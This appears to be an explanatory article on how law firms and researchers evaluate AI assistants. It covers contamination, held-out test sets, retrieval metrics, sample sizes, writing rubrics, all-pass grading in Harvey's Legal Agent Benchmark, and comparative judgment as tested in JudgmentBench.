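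OpenAI weighted HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, towards difficult cases. It contains 525 cases in patient care, documentation and medical research. Each is a conversation between a physician and ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff, and physicians also wrote the rubrics, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. About a third of the cases came from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also selected from a larger pool to over-represent the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

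ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4, scored 59.0 on this set. Before the release, physicians had tried the product on 6,924 conversations in their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Both figures can be right, because the physicians' requests were ordinary and many were presumably easy, while OpenAI made this set hard on purpose.

A safe and accurate response can still lose rubric points for leaving something out. Human physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, which does not mean that they give bad advice more than half the time. The score is useful for comparing systems and finding their weaknesses, but comparisons with other companies' models need some care because OpenAI's own models helped to determine which cases count as hard.

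OpenAI gives a similar warning about its mental-health tests, saying that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

### Fresh cases and held-out cases

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, found that unaddressed contamination risks were widespread. Rudd and colleagues describe several ways to check whether a model has met a case in training. One is to give the model the first half of the case and see whether it can reproduce the rest. Another is to compare the case directly with the training data, which requires access to that data. A model that fails to recite a case may still have learned from it, so a clean result is only mildly reassuring.

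Another approach is to keep collecting cases that are newer than the model. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, gather discussions every week from four online medical communities, two of them Chinese. They keep text-only posts from 2023 onwards that have a reply from a verified physician. Three language-model programs then process each thread:

1. The first separates the patient's account, the question and the physician's advice.
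2. The second checks whether the account contains enough information to answer the question, and compares the advice with published medical evidence. It discards the whole case if the evidence contradicts any part of the advice.
3. The third confirms that every detail appears in the original thread, and writes up the case.

This process had produced 2,756 cases across 38 specialties by the time of the paper. Two physicians checked a random 50 and approved nearly all of them. The rule in the second step keeps out bad advice, but it probably also removes some questions on which doctors reasonably depart from the guidelines.

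Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff than on the full set. Yan and colleagues attribute this to both contamination and outdated knowledge, which are hard to separate. Qwen3-14B, a small model, scored 8.7% on cases from January 2026, against 15.5% on the full set. When it could search medical sources, its score on the January cases rose to 15.5%, which suggests that missing knowledge caused much of the drop. But search might have helped just as much on the older cases, and the January cases may have been harder. The score of GPT-5.2, the best of the 38, fell only from 39.2% to 36.8%.

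New cases also become less reliable over time, because later models may train on them. The paper's title described the benchmark as "contamination-free" in the first version and "contamination-limited" in the conference proceedings.

A law firm's private contracts are less likely than forum posts to be in a model's training data, but contracts that listed companies have filed with a regulator may well be. The firm should also find out whether its model supplier keeps the test cases or trains on them, because every test run sends them to the supplier.

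The firm also needs a held-out set that its engineers can't see. It might show them 60 of the 100 cases and keep back the other 40, with a similar mix of tasks in each part. Altered versions of the same contract have to go in the same part. If the engineers can study the haulage case, the version without the sole-remedy sentence is no longer a fair test. Once somebody has used a held-out case to correct the assistant, the firm needs to move it to the visible set and write a replacement.

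### Query sets for document retrieval

An assistant that searches a library before it answers can give a wrong answer because the search missed the right document or because the model misread it. Harvey tests the search separately. Its experts write a set of queries, from common questions to highly specialised ones, and list the most relevant documents for each.

Suppose a lawyer asks whether a court might refuse to enforce the sole-remedy wording, and the experts have listed five relevant documents. The search returns ten documents, four of which are on the list. Its precision, the share of the returned documents that are relevant, is 40%. Its recall, the share of the relevant documents that it found, is 80%. For legal research, low recall is usually worse than low precision, because a lawyer can skip an irrelevant document but can't read one that never appeared.

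Harvey also uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit when the most important documents come near the top. In a simple version, experts grade each document's importance, and the measure divides each grade by log₂(position + 1) and adds the results. Suppose the leading case has a grade of 3, a practice note has a grade of 1, and nothing else is relevant. The best order gives 3/1 + 1/1.58, or about 3.63. If the note comes first and the leading case tenth, the total is 1/1 + 3/3.46, or about 1.87. Dividing 1.87 by the best possible total of 3.63 gives a score of 0.51. Precision and recall over the ten results would be the same in both orders.

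Harvey reports that these measures have predicted user satisfaction well, though it gives no figures. The measures are only as accurate as the experts' lists. Nobody has read every document in a library of thousands, so a search that finds a useful case the experts left out will lose marks for it. An expert should occasionally check the results counted as irrelevant and add any useful ones to the list.

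### How many cases are enough

The number of test cases needed depends on how precise the pass rate must be. Rudd and colleagues use the standard formula n = z² × m(1 − m)/ε², where n is the number of cases, m is the expected pass rate, ε is the acceptable margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected pass rate of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 246 cases. Because ε is squared, halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

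A set with no failures needs a different calculation. If the assistant's true failure rate were 3%, the chance of 100 passes in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. So a perfect result on 100 cases is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

| Number of cases | Margin around an 80% pass rate | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
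|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 14% |
| 50 | 11 points | 6% |
| 100 | 8 points | 3% |
| 400 | 4 points | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 0.3% |

The figures apply to each part of the set as well as to the whole. With 36 contract reviews, the margin of error around a score of 80% is about 13 points, and with the 40 held-out cases it is only slightly smaller. In the *InclusionMed* results, the ten leading models' scores on follow-up care in HealthBench Professional range from 29.0 to 85.2. Those scores are based on at most six cases, so chance could account for much of the spread.

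The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent random draws from the work being tested. The firm learns less from ten questions about one haulage agreement than from one question about each of ten agreements, and running one case ten times only shows how consistent the assistant is on that case. The firm did not pick the rare and dangerous cases at random, so a margin calculated from them does not apply to ordinary use.

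A firm that wants to rule out a failure rate above 1% on contract reviews would need about 300 test cases, and the system would have to pass them all. At half a day of a specialist's time per case, that is 150 working days. Most firms will settle for fewer and have a lawyer keep checking the schedules.

When reviewers compare two versions on the same cases, only the cases whose results change help show which version is better. If the new model from the earlier example raised the score from 81 to 86 out of 100 while seven old passes became failures, then twelve old failures became passes. Nineteen tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as twelve to seven about 36% of the time, so the five-point gain could easily be luck.

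## Writing reference answers and grading criteria

The firm needs to define a pass before it can count passes. For each test case, an expert has to write the standard down as a reference answer, a rubric or both.

### When a reference answer is enough

A reference answer is enough when correct answers differ only in wording, as they do for most of the look-ups in the firm's set. If a lawyer asks how much notice the food manufacturer must give to end the haulage agreement, the author can write "90 days, in writing" and add that "three months" is wrong. An associate can check any answer against this reference answer.

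Two good lawyers would write different reviews of the whole contract, however, and a marker with only one of those reviews as a reference must decide which differences from it matter. Nagl describes a German exercise in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 mock law exam scripts, using a model solution but no scheme for allocating points. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. The gap between extremes grows with the number of graders, so two associates would usually differ by less, but the model solution clearly did not establish what each part was worth. According to Nagl's survey, writing a rubric for the particular task does more than any other design choice to align automated judges with human graders.

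Even when a case has a rubric, a reference answer is worth writing because the author has to do the task and will notice if a document is missing. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to do this for Microsoft's test of whether AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For some questions, one expert wrote the question and an ideal answer, and a second expert answered independently and then combined the two answers. For others, experts from a different organisation wrote the rubric, so that it would not just break the original answer into separate criteria.

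Even a carefully written reference answer may not be the best possible. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports a test of CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters' assistant for lawyers. Experienced attorneys reviewed its work on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each, and judged its answer stronger than the expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. Thomson Reuters tested its own product on its own tasks, and Alexander, a vice-president there, does not say how many attorneys judged each answer or whether they knew which answers came from the system.

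The result would matter for grading even if the true share were 10%. A grader who rewards resemblance to the reference will mark down a better answer wherever it improves on the reference. The firm should therefore treat its reference as one example of a passing answer. When a grader prefers the assistant's answer to the reference, the case author should find out why and correct the reference or the rubric.

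### Turning a vague criterion into checkable ones

Suppose the logistics specialist's first draft for the haulage case includes this criterion:

> Correctly explains the limits on the haulier's liability, including service credits, and gives appropriate advice.

Two associates could easily disagree about whether the assistant's answer meets it. The answer explains clause 14 correctly and gives some advice, but never mentions the service credits. The words "correctly" and "appropriate" also leave the associates to work out the law, which was the specialist's job. A better draft has one checkable point in each row and tells the marker what to accept:

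| Criterion | Note for the marker |
|---|---|
| States that service credits are the customer's only remedy for late or missed deliveries | Any wording with this meaning passes. Mentioning that credits exist does not. |
| States that the credits cannot exceed £4,000 a month | "5% of the monthly fee" also passes. |
| Explains that the £960,000 cap therefore gives the client nothing extra for late deliveries | The answer must connect the two provisions, not just describe both. |
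| Recommends a specific change to the sole-remedy wording before signing | Deleting it, narrowing it or adding a right to further damages all pass. "Review Schedule 3" does not. |

The third row addresses an objection Alexander makes to yes-or-no criteria. If two answers mention the right legal rule but only one applies it to the facts, a criterion that checks only for the mention will reward both. This is a fair criticism of many rubrics, but an author can add a criterion that checks whether the answer applies the rule.

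Shaik and colleagues found that their experts reliably wrote correct answers but needed several attempts to write criteria that others could mark. They list eight recurring faults, with examples from their own rubrics. Bundling several claims together is one. Some of the others are easy to miss:

- **The criterion depends on missing context.** "States downloads should be blocked" made sense beside the reference answer but not alone. The new version specified sensitive documents and devices that break the security rules.
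- **It repeats the question.** One criterion gave credit for stating that a board had three members, which the question had already said.
- **It demands one example among many.** A criterion required a goal of raising the share of self-sufficient participants in a programme from 18% to 35% over five years. The revision accepts any concrete, measurable goal.
- **It grades the layout.** Shaik and colleagues removed items such as "begins with an introductory paragraph", on the ground that such requirements belong in the instruction.

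Duplicate criteria are another fault because they count one finding twice. *LexRubric*'s experts had rules against testing the same legal point repeatedly and against excessive requirements.

Some figures need a stated tolerance. In one of Microsoft's finance questions, the expected profit is $420 million, and any answer from $400 million to $440 million passes. An estimate of what late deliveries might cost the manufacturer in a year would also need a range, but the maximum service credit does not, because it follows exactly from the contract.

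### Leaving room for answers the author did not foresee

Rubric authors could borrow two rules from German examination law. According to Nagl, an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently with weighty reasons, though a weakly argued solution may earn fewer points. The examiner also must not penalise the same error twice, and so judges later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision.

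The second rule matters when criteria build on one another. Shaik and colleagues saw one wrong figure make an answer fail several later criteria. If the assistant misread the haulage fee as £90,000 a month, it would put the maximum credit at £4,500. The criteria's author can avoid penalising this mistake twice by giving the fee its own criterion and accepting a maximum credit of 5% of whatever fee the answer uses.

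To allow for alternative solutions, the author can base the criterion on the result the client needs, as the note on the sole-remedy wording does. If an answer makes an argument the rubric doesn't cover, such as that a court would refuse to enforce the wording, associates should send the argument to the owner of the standard instead of failing the answer. If the owner accepts it, the author adds it to the rubric and the associates re-mark every answer to that case. Nagl found no study that had tested an automated grader on defensible alternatives or follow-on errors, so it is unclear how often these graders fail good but unexpected answers.

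### Weights and penalties

If the firm keeps the two original rows on clause 14, adds the four above and counts all six equally, the haulage answer scores two out of six. The specialist might instead give each clause 14 row one point and the new rows five, three, two and four points, in that order. The answer then scores 2 out of 16, or 13%, which better reflects its value to the client.

A penalty is a criterion with negative points for a statement that would do harm. Suppose the firm deducts six points for advising the client that the agreement is safe to sign as drafted. An answer that covered only clause 14 and gave that advice would score (2 − 6)/16, or −25%. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same calculation for medical consultations. It adds up the positive and negative weights that apply and divides the result by the total of all the positive weights.

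Experts don't assign weights to criteria consistently. Shaik and colleagues collected weights but treated the weighted scores as secondary because some experts were stricter than others. The models ranked the same with and without weights. A firm may therefore do as well with two levels, essential and secondary, as with a scale from one to ten.

In RubricsTree, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the criteria for judging a personal health assistant as a tree and divide the weight equally at every fork, so nobody sets weights by hand. If the haulage rubric had one branch for the legal position and one for the advice, each would carry half the score. Four criteria under the first branch would then be worth an eighth each, and a single criterion under the second would be worth a half. This removes arguments over individual numbers, but whoever designs the tree still decides what counts most.

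### Reviewing the criteria before use

Shaik and colleagues put each rubric through a loop with three steps:

1. A language model checks every criterion for the known faults and gives a short reason for each flag. The flags only tell the experts where to look first.
2. An expert, either the author or a colleague, examines each flagged criterion and decides to keep it, modify it, split it, merge it with another or delete it.
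3. An independent reviewer runs the automated check again on the revised rubric and resolves whatever remains.

Most rubrics needed two or three rounds of revision. A model is well suited to the first step, spotting two claims joined by "and", because this takes no legal knowledge. Deciding whether the claims belong together often does. There is little evidence that the process works. Shaik and colleagues reported how much three automated judges agreed with each other when applying the finished criteria, but did not compare the judges with human graders or test the unrevised rubrics.

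Gong and colleagues needed a quicker method because their benchmark has 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria, mostly questions a competent doctor would ask. They used language models to draft the criteria from medical guidelines. Three experts then voted separately on whether to keep each one and suggested changes. The team kept criteria with at least two votes in favour, merged those that overlapped, and reworded the rest based on the experts' suggestions.

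Majority voting removes one expert's pet requirements, but it can also remove a criterion that only one of the three knows enough to value. The logistics specialist may know that supermarkets charge suppliers for late stock, while two general commercial lawyers think a criterion about those charges is excessive and vote it down. In a small set, the owner could review every criterion that gets a single vote before anyone deletes it. Voting also can't add a criterion that nobody proposed.

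That last weakness may be shrinking as models improve. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) compared rubrics written by GPT-5.6 Sol with hand-written ones for 20 legal and deal-review tasks, and concluded that models are now limited by how well they rank criteria, not by how well they generate them. If so, experts should spend their time choosing from a long list of generated criteria rather than writing a list from scratch, provided they first note their own criteria from the task alone.

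### What yes-or-no criteria add

RubricsTree provides some evidence that specific criteria bring an automated judge's grades closer to those of experts. A panel led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real questions from users of a health assistant and settled on more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. For each new question, a model selects the relevant criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting grades with those of six other experts. They made the same comparison for an existing automated method that scores answers against general principles.

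The main measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It rose from 0.431 with the older method to 0.787 with RubricsTree. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely numerical scores match, rose from 0.291 to 0.876.

| Type of question | Kappa, general principles | Kappa, RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
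| Health data | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Action plan | 0.364 | 0.806 |
| Symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |
| Explanation | 0.304 | 0.657 |

The improvement can't be attributed to the yes-or-no format alone, because RubricsTree also used criteria with more clinical content and left out irrelevant ones, and the comparison did not test these changes separately. Agreement was lowest on explanations, whose quality is presumably hardest to reduce to a list of points. A law firm might expect a similar pattern, with closer agreement on whether an answer gives the £4,000 figure than on whether a client would understand the advice.

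### Criteria drift and the order of work

Reading real answers will change some of an expert's criteria, however carefully they were drafted. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named this criteria drift. Participants graded a model's outputs while a tool helped them turn their standards into automatic checks. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five began to interpret their existing criteria differently as they went on. They had to grade outputs before they could state the criteria they needed for grading.

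The same thing could happen in the haulage case. One answer might give the maximum credit as £4,000 for each late delivery. The specialist had not thought of that error, and would add "a month, not a delivery" to the note. A shift in interpretation is harder to notice. The specialist might pass the first answer that recommends "revisiting the remedies", then fail the sixth for the same words after seeing better advice in between.

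Drift is not always an improvement. Szymanski and colleagues, whose dietitians turned from follow-up questions to layout after reading some answers, ask how much of such change is real learning and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. The firm can get most of the benefit and limit the risk by working in this order:

1. The specialist writes the criteria from the partner's note and the agreement alone.
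2. The specialist marks about ten answers from several different models, giving a reason for every failure. Using only the current assistant's answers would fit the rubric to its habits.
3. The specialist revises the criteria and records why. A new criterion needs a reason in the agreement or the client's situation. Dropping one because every answer failed it is not a good reason.
4. The second reviewer checks the revision, and the owner fixes it as version 1.
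5. The associates mark everything with version 1, including the ten answers the specialist has already marked.

The last step is tedious, but without it the early answers would be graded by a different standard from the later ones. For the second step, a specialist can borrow an idea from *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), whose tool, Attune, looks for criteria that group answers with the same score and separate them from answers with other scores. The specialist can do this on paper by sorting ten answers into good, middling and poor piles and asking what distinguishes the piles.

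### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026, with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria, about 60 per task. It tests agents, which are AI systems that work through a job in many steps, opening files and writing documents as they go. Grupen and colleagues started from real client matters and divided them into jobs that a partner would give to an associate. They used a pipeline that generates documents and scenarios to produce enough tasks. The instructions average only 50 words, and the folders contain irrelevant files as well as important ones. LawNext reports that the code and part of the dataset are public.

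In one task, a buyer is about to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. The agent must find the change-of-control provisions in Crestview's contracts, which give the other party rights if the company is sold, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder holds eight material contracts, along with an annual report, a pay plan and other papers. Harvey planted nine legal issues in these documents and wrote 57 criteria, four to nine for each issue. The criteria cover the facts, how serious the issue is, how much money is at stake and what to do about it. An easy criterion is whether the memo reports that a licence from a company called Pinnacle stops being exclusive after the sale. A harder one is whether it reconciles the different definitions of "change of control" across the contracts.

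LAB uses all-pass grading. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published later in May, reported the first results, in which Claude Opus 4.7 led, passing 7.1% of tasks. By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.1% in the run by Vals AI. Harvey had corrected some of the tasks in between and the testing software had changed, so not all of that rise comes from better models.

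Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also scores a task zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an unsupported or false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly affect which outputs lawyers prefer, and grading by rubric alone would miss any hallucination the criteria don't cover. The highest score under this rule is 20.8%, for OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2.

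### Does all-pass grading make sense?

These pass rates are much lower than the share of individual criteria that the same systems meet, partly because a system must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a system meets each criterion 94% of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of meeting all 60 is 0.94 to the power of 60, or 2.4%. The last column below applies this formula to published results, all from sets of 120 private tasks.

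| Run | System | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Tasks expected with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | 2% |
| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% |
| Vals AI, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 9% |

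Four of the five systems passed about three to seven times as many tasks as they would if each criterion failed independently, so their failures must come in clusters. The exception, Muse Spark 1.3, averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, which turned many passes into failures. Some tasks are easier than others, and rubrics also vary in length. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, the same 94% success rate on each criterion would produce a pass rate of 8%.

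Clusters also arise because several criteria depend on one finding. An agent that never opens the Pinnacle licence will fail every criterion about it. If agents always met either all or none of the criteria for each of the nine issues in the Crestview task, a 94% success rate on issues would mean passing the task 57% of the time. The real results lie between 2% and 57%, which suggests that agents both miss whole issues and omit single details from issues they have found.

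Grupen and colleagues argue for all-pass grading on the grounds that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful. This argument is convincing for whole issues. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, likewise compare all-pass grading to a lawyer's review, in which a memo that misses a material deadline is incomplete. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) independently adopted the rule for research tasks.

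The argument is much weaker for single details. *The Coverage Selection Gap* quotes a LAB criterion that requires the executive summary to include the total contract value of $43.2 million. On a strict reading, a memo that gave the figure on the next page would fail the criterion and therefore the whole task. It would score zero, the same as a memo that missed five contracts, even though a partner could fix it in a minute.

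The pass rate also depends on how finely the author divides the criteria. Splitting a compound criterion makes marking more reliable, but gives the system another chance to fail. It also adds another chance for a marking error. If an automated judge wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a 60-criterion task would pass only 55% of the time. This is why it matters that *Legal Research Bench* checked its judge against attorneys before using it.

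All-pass grading is also a blunt way to measure improvement. Geng and Liu gave agents extra legal procedures and checking tools. For one agent, the share of criteria met rose by about ten points to 89.9%, while the number of tasks passed nearly tripled, from 47 to 137 out of some 1,250. Nearly nine tasks in ten still counted as failures, and the pass count doesn't show how close they came. *RRSI* (2026) also used LAB to improve agents but scored the share of criteria met, which gave about 14,000 verdicts per run from 160 tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes a near-pass rate as well, counting tasks that missed no more than one or two criteria.

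For a release decision, the firm can apply the all-pass rule only to the essential criteria and report the share of secondary criteria met separately. In the haulage case, the four rows on the service credits would be essential, and the exclusion of indirect losses might be secondary. An answer that missed only that exclusion would pass with a comment, and the assistant's original answer would still fail. The owner has to choose the essential criteria before seeing any scores, because afterwards they will be tempted to demote the ones the assistant failed.

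## Scoring against criteria or comparing two answers

With a rubric, an associate marks one answer at a time against criteria the author has already set. In comparative judgment, the associate sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they rate one on its own.

The two protocols record different things. Suppose a second version of the firm's assistant finds the service credits in the haulage agreement, works out the £4,000 and recommends a change, but writes badly and skips clause 14. Under the weighted rubric it scores 12 out of 16, against 2 for the original answer, and the score doesn't reflect the bad writing. An associate comparing the two answers would weigh the writing along with everything else, but would record only which answer they preferred.

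Interest in comparing answers is growing because much legal work has no single right answer. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that legal quality is often a matter of degree, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which answer is better. The benchmark therefore ranks answers by the preferences of several attorneys, whereas most tasks in the original LegalBench had fixed labels.

### How comparisons become a ranking

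If there are only two versions, the firm can just count wins. With three or more, the usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each version a strength *s* and predicts the result of any match:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose lawyers prefer version A to version B 75% of the time, and B to C two thirds of the time. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit both results, since 6/(6 + 2) is 75% and 2/(2 + 1) is two thirds. They also predict that lawyers would prefer A to C 6/(6 + 1) of the time, or about 86%, although nobody has compared the two.

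Real votes don't fit the formula this neatly, so software looks for the strengths that best fit all the results together. De la Roche (2025), in *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, gives an example from Harvey, where lawyers vote on pairs of answers every month. Model A beat Model B in 79% of votes, and Model C beat Model A in 57%. The formula predicts from those two results that C would beat B 84% of the time, but C won only 70%. Harvey's published ratings imply that A and C would each beat B about 73% of the time.

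Harvey reports the strengths as Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same formula on a different scale. Model D scored 1500, C 1469, A 1467 and B 1294. De la Roche concludes that B is clearly the worst, that A and C are too close to separate, and that D's lead is slight. The ratings predict how often one model wins but not by how much, so a model that is always slightly better can get the same rating as one that is always far better.

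The number of comparisons grows quickly as systems are added. If five lawyers judge every pair of five systems on 100 tasks, they make 5,000 comparisons, and with ten systems they make 22,500. But they can skip many of the pairs. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education, and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Each comparison involves two items, so ranking 20 answers takes about 100 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to cover every pair.

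The pairs should be random. Some software chooses each new pair based on the results so far, which makes the ranking look more reliable than it is. Extra comparisons do little to improve reliability when the judges have different preferences. In three of the datasets, people compared samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza, and reliability stayed low even with more than 100 comparisons per item.

### The JudgmentBench experiment

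Yang and colleagues released JudgmentBench in May 2026 to test both protocols on the same legal tasks with the same pool of lawyers. To say which protocol works better, they had to know which answers were better, and they couldn't use either protocol to find out. They therefore produced answers of different quality on purpose:

1. They took 30 tasks, with their expert-written rubrics, from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 that belongs to Harvey. In one task the lawyer must redraft an indemnity clause in the client's favour, and in another prepare questions for a first interview with a defendant.
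2. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, answered every task at three levels. The instructions were identical except for a profile that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.
3. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, went through the tasks in random order. On one task a lawyer scored three answers, one from each level, against the rubric. On the next, the lawyer compared three answers in pairs, and so on alternately.

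The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. Comparisons matched the intended order better and took less than half the time:

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

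For rubrics, the first row shows how often the answer from the higher level got the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The rank correlation is 1 when the order is exactly right and −1 when it is reversed, and the table gives its average over the 30 tasks.

### Why a modest gap became a large one

The modest gap between 67% and 54% grows when many judgments are pooled. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. At 54%, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

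The actual results are close to this. In the pooled comparisons, "good" ranked above "intermediate" on 93% of tasks and "excellent" ranked above "good" on 83%. With the rubric scores, which Yang and colleagues averaged, the figures were 60% and 53%, which are hard to distinguish from chance.

A law firm will rarely have 17 lawyers to spare for one test case. With three lawyers, the majority would be right about 74% of the time for comparisons and 56% for rubric scores, so neither method would reliably show which of two similar answers is better. But a firm choosing between two versions of its assistant can combine results from many cases. If one lawyer compares the two versions on each of 100 cases, and the better version wins 67 of them, the margin of error is about 9 points, which is small enough to show a real preference.

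Pooling judgments only removes random error. If most lawyers prefer long answers, or if the rubric leaves out what makes one answer better, more judgments will only make the firm more confident in the wrong ranking.

### How much of the advantage was length

The model wrote longer answers when it was told to write excellent work. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer from the higher level was longer, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Someone who knew no law could have picked the higher-level answer much more often than the lawyers did by always choosing the longer one.

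Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the intermediate answer so that it was longer by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate answer had 600, the new intermediate answer had about 1,400. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

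To estimate how much length contributed, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. With L for the effect of length and Q for everything else, in percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The estimate is rough, and the share not associated with length could be from 6% to 57%.

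If the assumption holds, lawyers comparing answers of equal length would choose the excellent one about 57% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 300 pairs were only part of the data and length may have raised the rubric scores too. Still, much of the apparent advantage of comparisons could disappear if the answers were the same length.

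The length effect is not necessarily all bias. A review of the haulage agreement is longer if it covers Schedule 3, and the lawyer is right to prefer the longer one. The new versions may also have contained more useful analysis than the originals, and the experiment cannot separate a preference for better analysis from a preference for length.

### Other reasons for caution

The experiment does not show why the rubrics did so badly. Total scores varied widely, but when the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, the two answers got the same score about three quarters of the time. One possible explanation is that a single model wrote all the answers from the same document extracts. It may have made much the same points at every level but developed them better at the higher ones. A criterion that checks only whether a point is mentioned would miss that difference.

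All the rubrics also came from one collection. Each had between two and 26 criteria, whereas Harvey's newer Legal Agent Benchmark has about 60 per task. Nagl objects that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about this set of rubrics than about rubrics in general.

Nagl also points out that the prompts raised or lowered all six dimensions together, while real answers differ in which issues they deal with. A good rubric would easily separate an elegant haulage review that misses the service credits from a clumsy one that finds them. Yang and colleagues did test answers that were strong on some dimensions and weaker on others, and comparisons kept a similar lead over scoring against criteria. But the only judge in that test was a language model, GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether the result would hold with lawyers as judges.

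The comparisons were fast partly because each answer appeared in two of the three, so the lawyer didn't have to read it afresh each time. But some of the time was probably saved by checking less carefully. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, and the instructions let lawyers skim them. A lawyer who spends two minutes on two reviews of a 40-page contract is unlikely to open the schedules, and may well rely on how thorough each review looks.

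The most experienced lawyers, those with 20 or more years in practice, were the least likely to agree with the intended order. They chose the higher level in 56% of comparisons, against 74% for those with four to seven years. Perhaps they were less impressed by length, or perhaps they disagreed with the model's version of excellent work. There were only seven of them, so the difference may also be due to chance.

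I think JudgmentBench is good evidence that lawyers can sense a difference in overall quality that a short rubric misses, but much weaker evidence that comparisons are better at catching the errors that hurt clients.

### Why a winning answer may still be unsafe

A comparison has a winner even when both answers are bad. If two versions of the assistant both miss the sole-remedy sentence, the lawyer will pick the one that explains clause 14 more clearly, and the client will still lose the remedy.

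The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limitation. Multiplying every strength by ten leaves every predicted result unchanged, so no particular strength can mean "good enough to send to a client". A version's rating also depends on its opponents, so a version can rank first just because the others are worse.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in medicine using 26,804 blind comparisons by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative rating meant a clinically meaningful failure. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did not all face the same cases, so this difference does not prove that GPT-OSS 120B is more dangerous, but the preference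 ranking alone could not have revealed either failure rate.

A smaller set of 5,168 comparisons, in which the same clinician rated both answers, gives a fairer picture. Clinicians rated the answer they chose as less safe than the other in only 4.0% of cases, and as equally safe in another 42%. Many of the tied pairs were presumably fine, but two equally harmful answers would also count as a tie. On questions about heart traces, 89.9% of the answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, and the better of two such answers would still have been unusable.

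A rubric can show that an answer falls below a fixed standard, and show where it falls short, provided that somebody wrote the relevant criterion. For this reason Yang and colleagues do not recommend dropping rubrics. A vote records only a single preference, whereas marks on each criterion help to explain that preference and let others check what the evaluation measured. Yang and colleagues suggest that a rubric might guide the person comparing the answers as well as produce a score.

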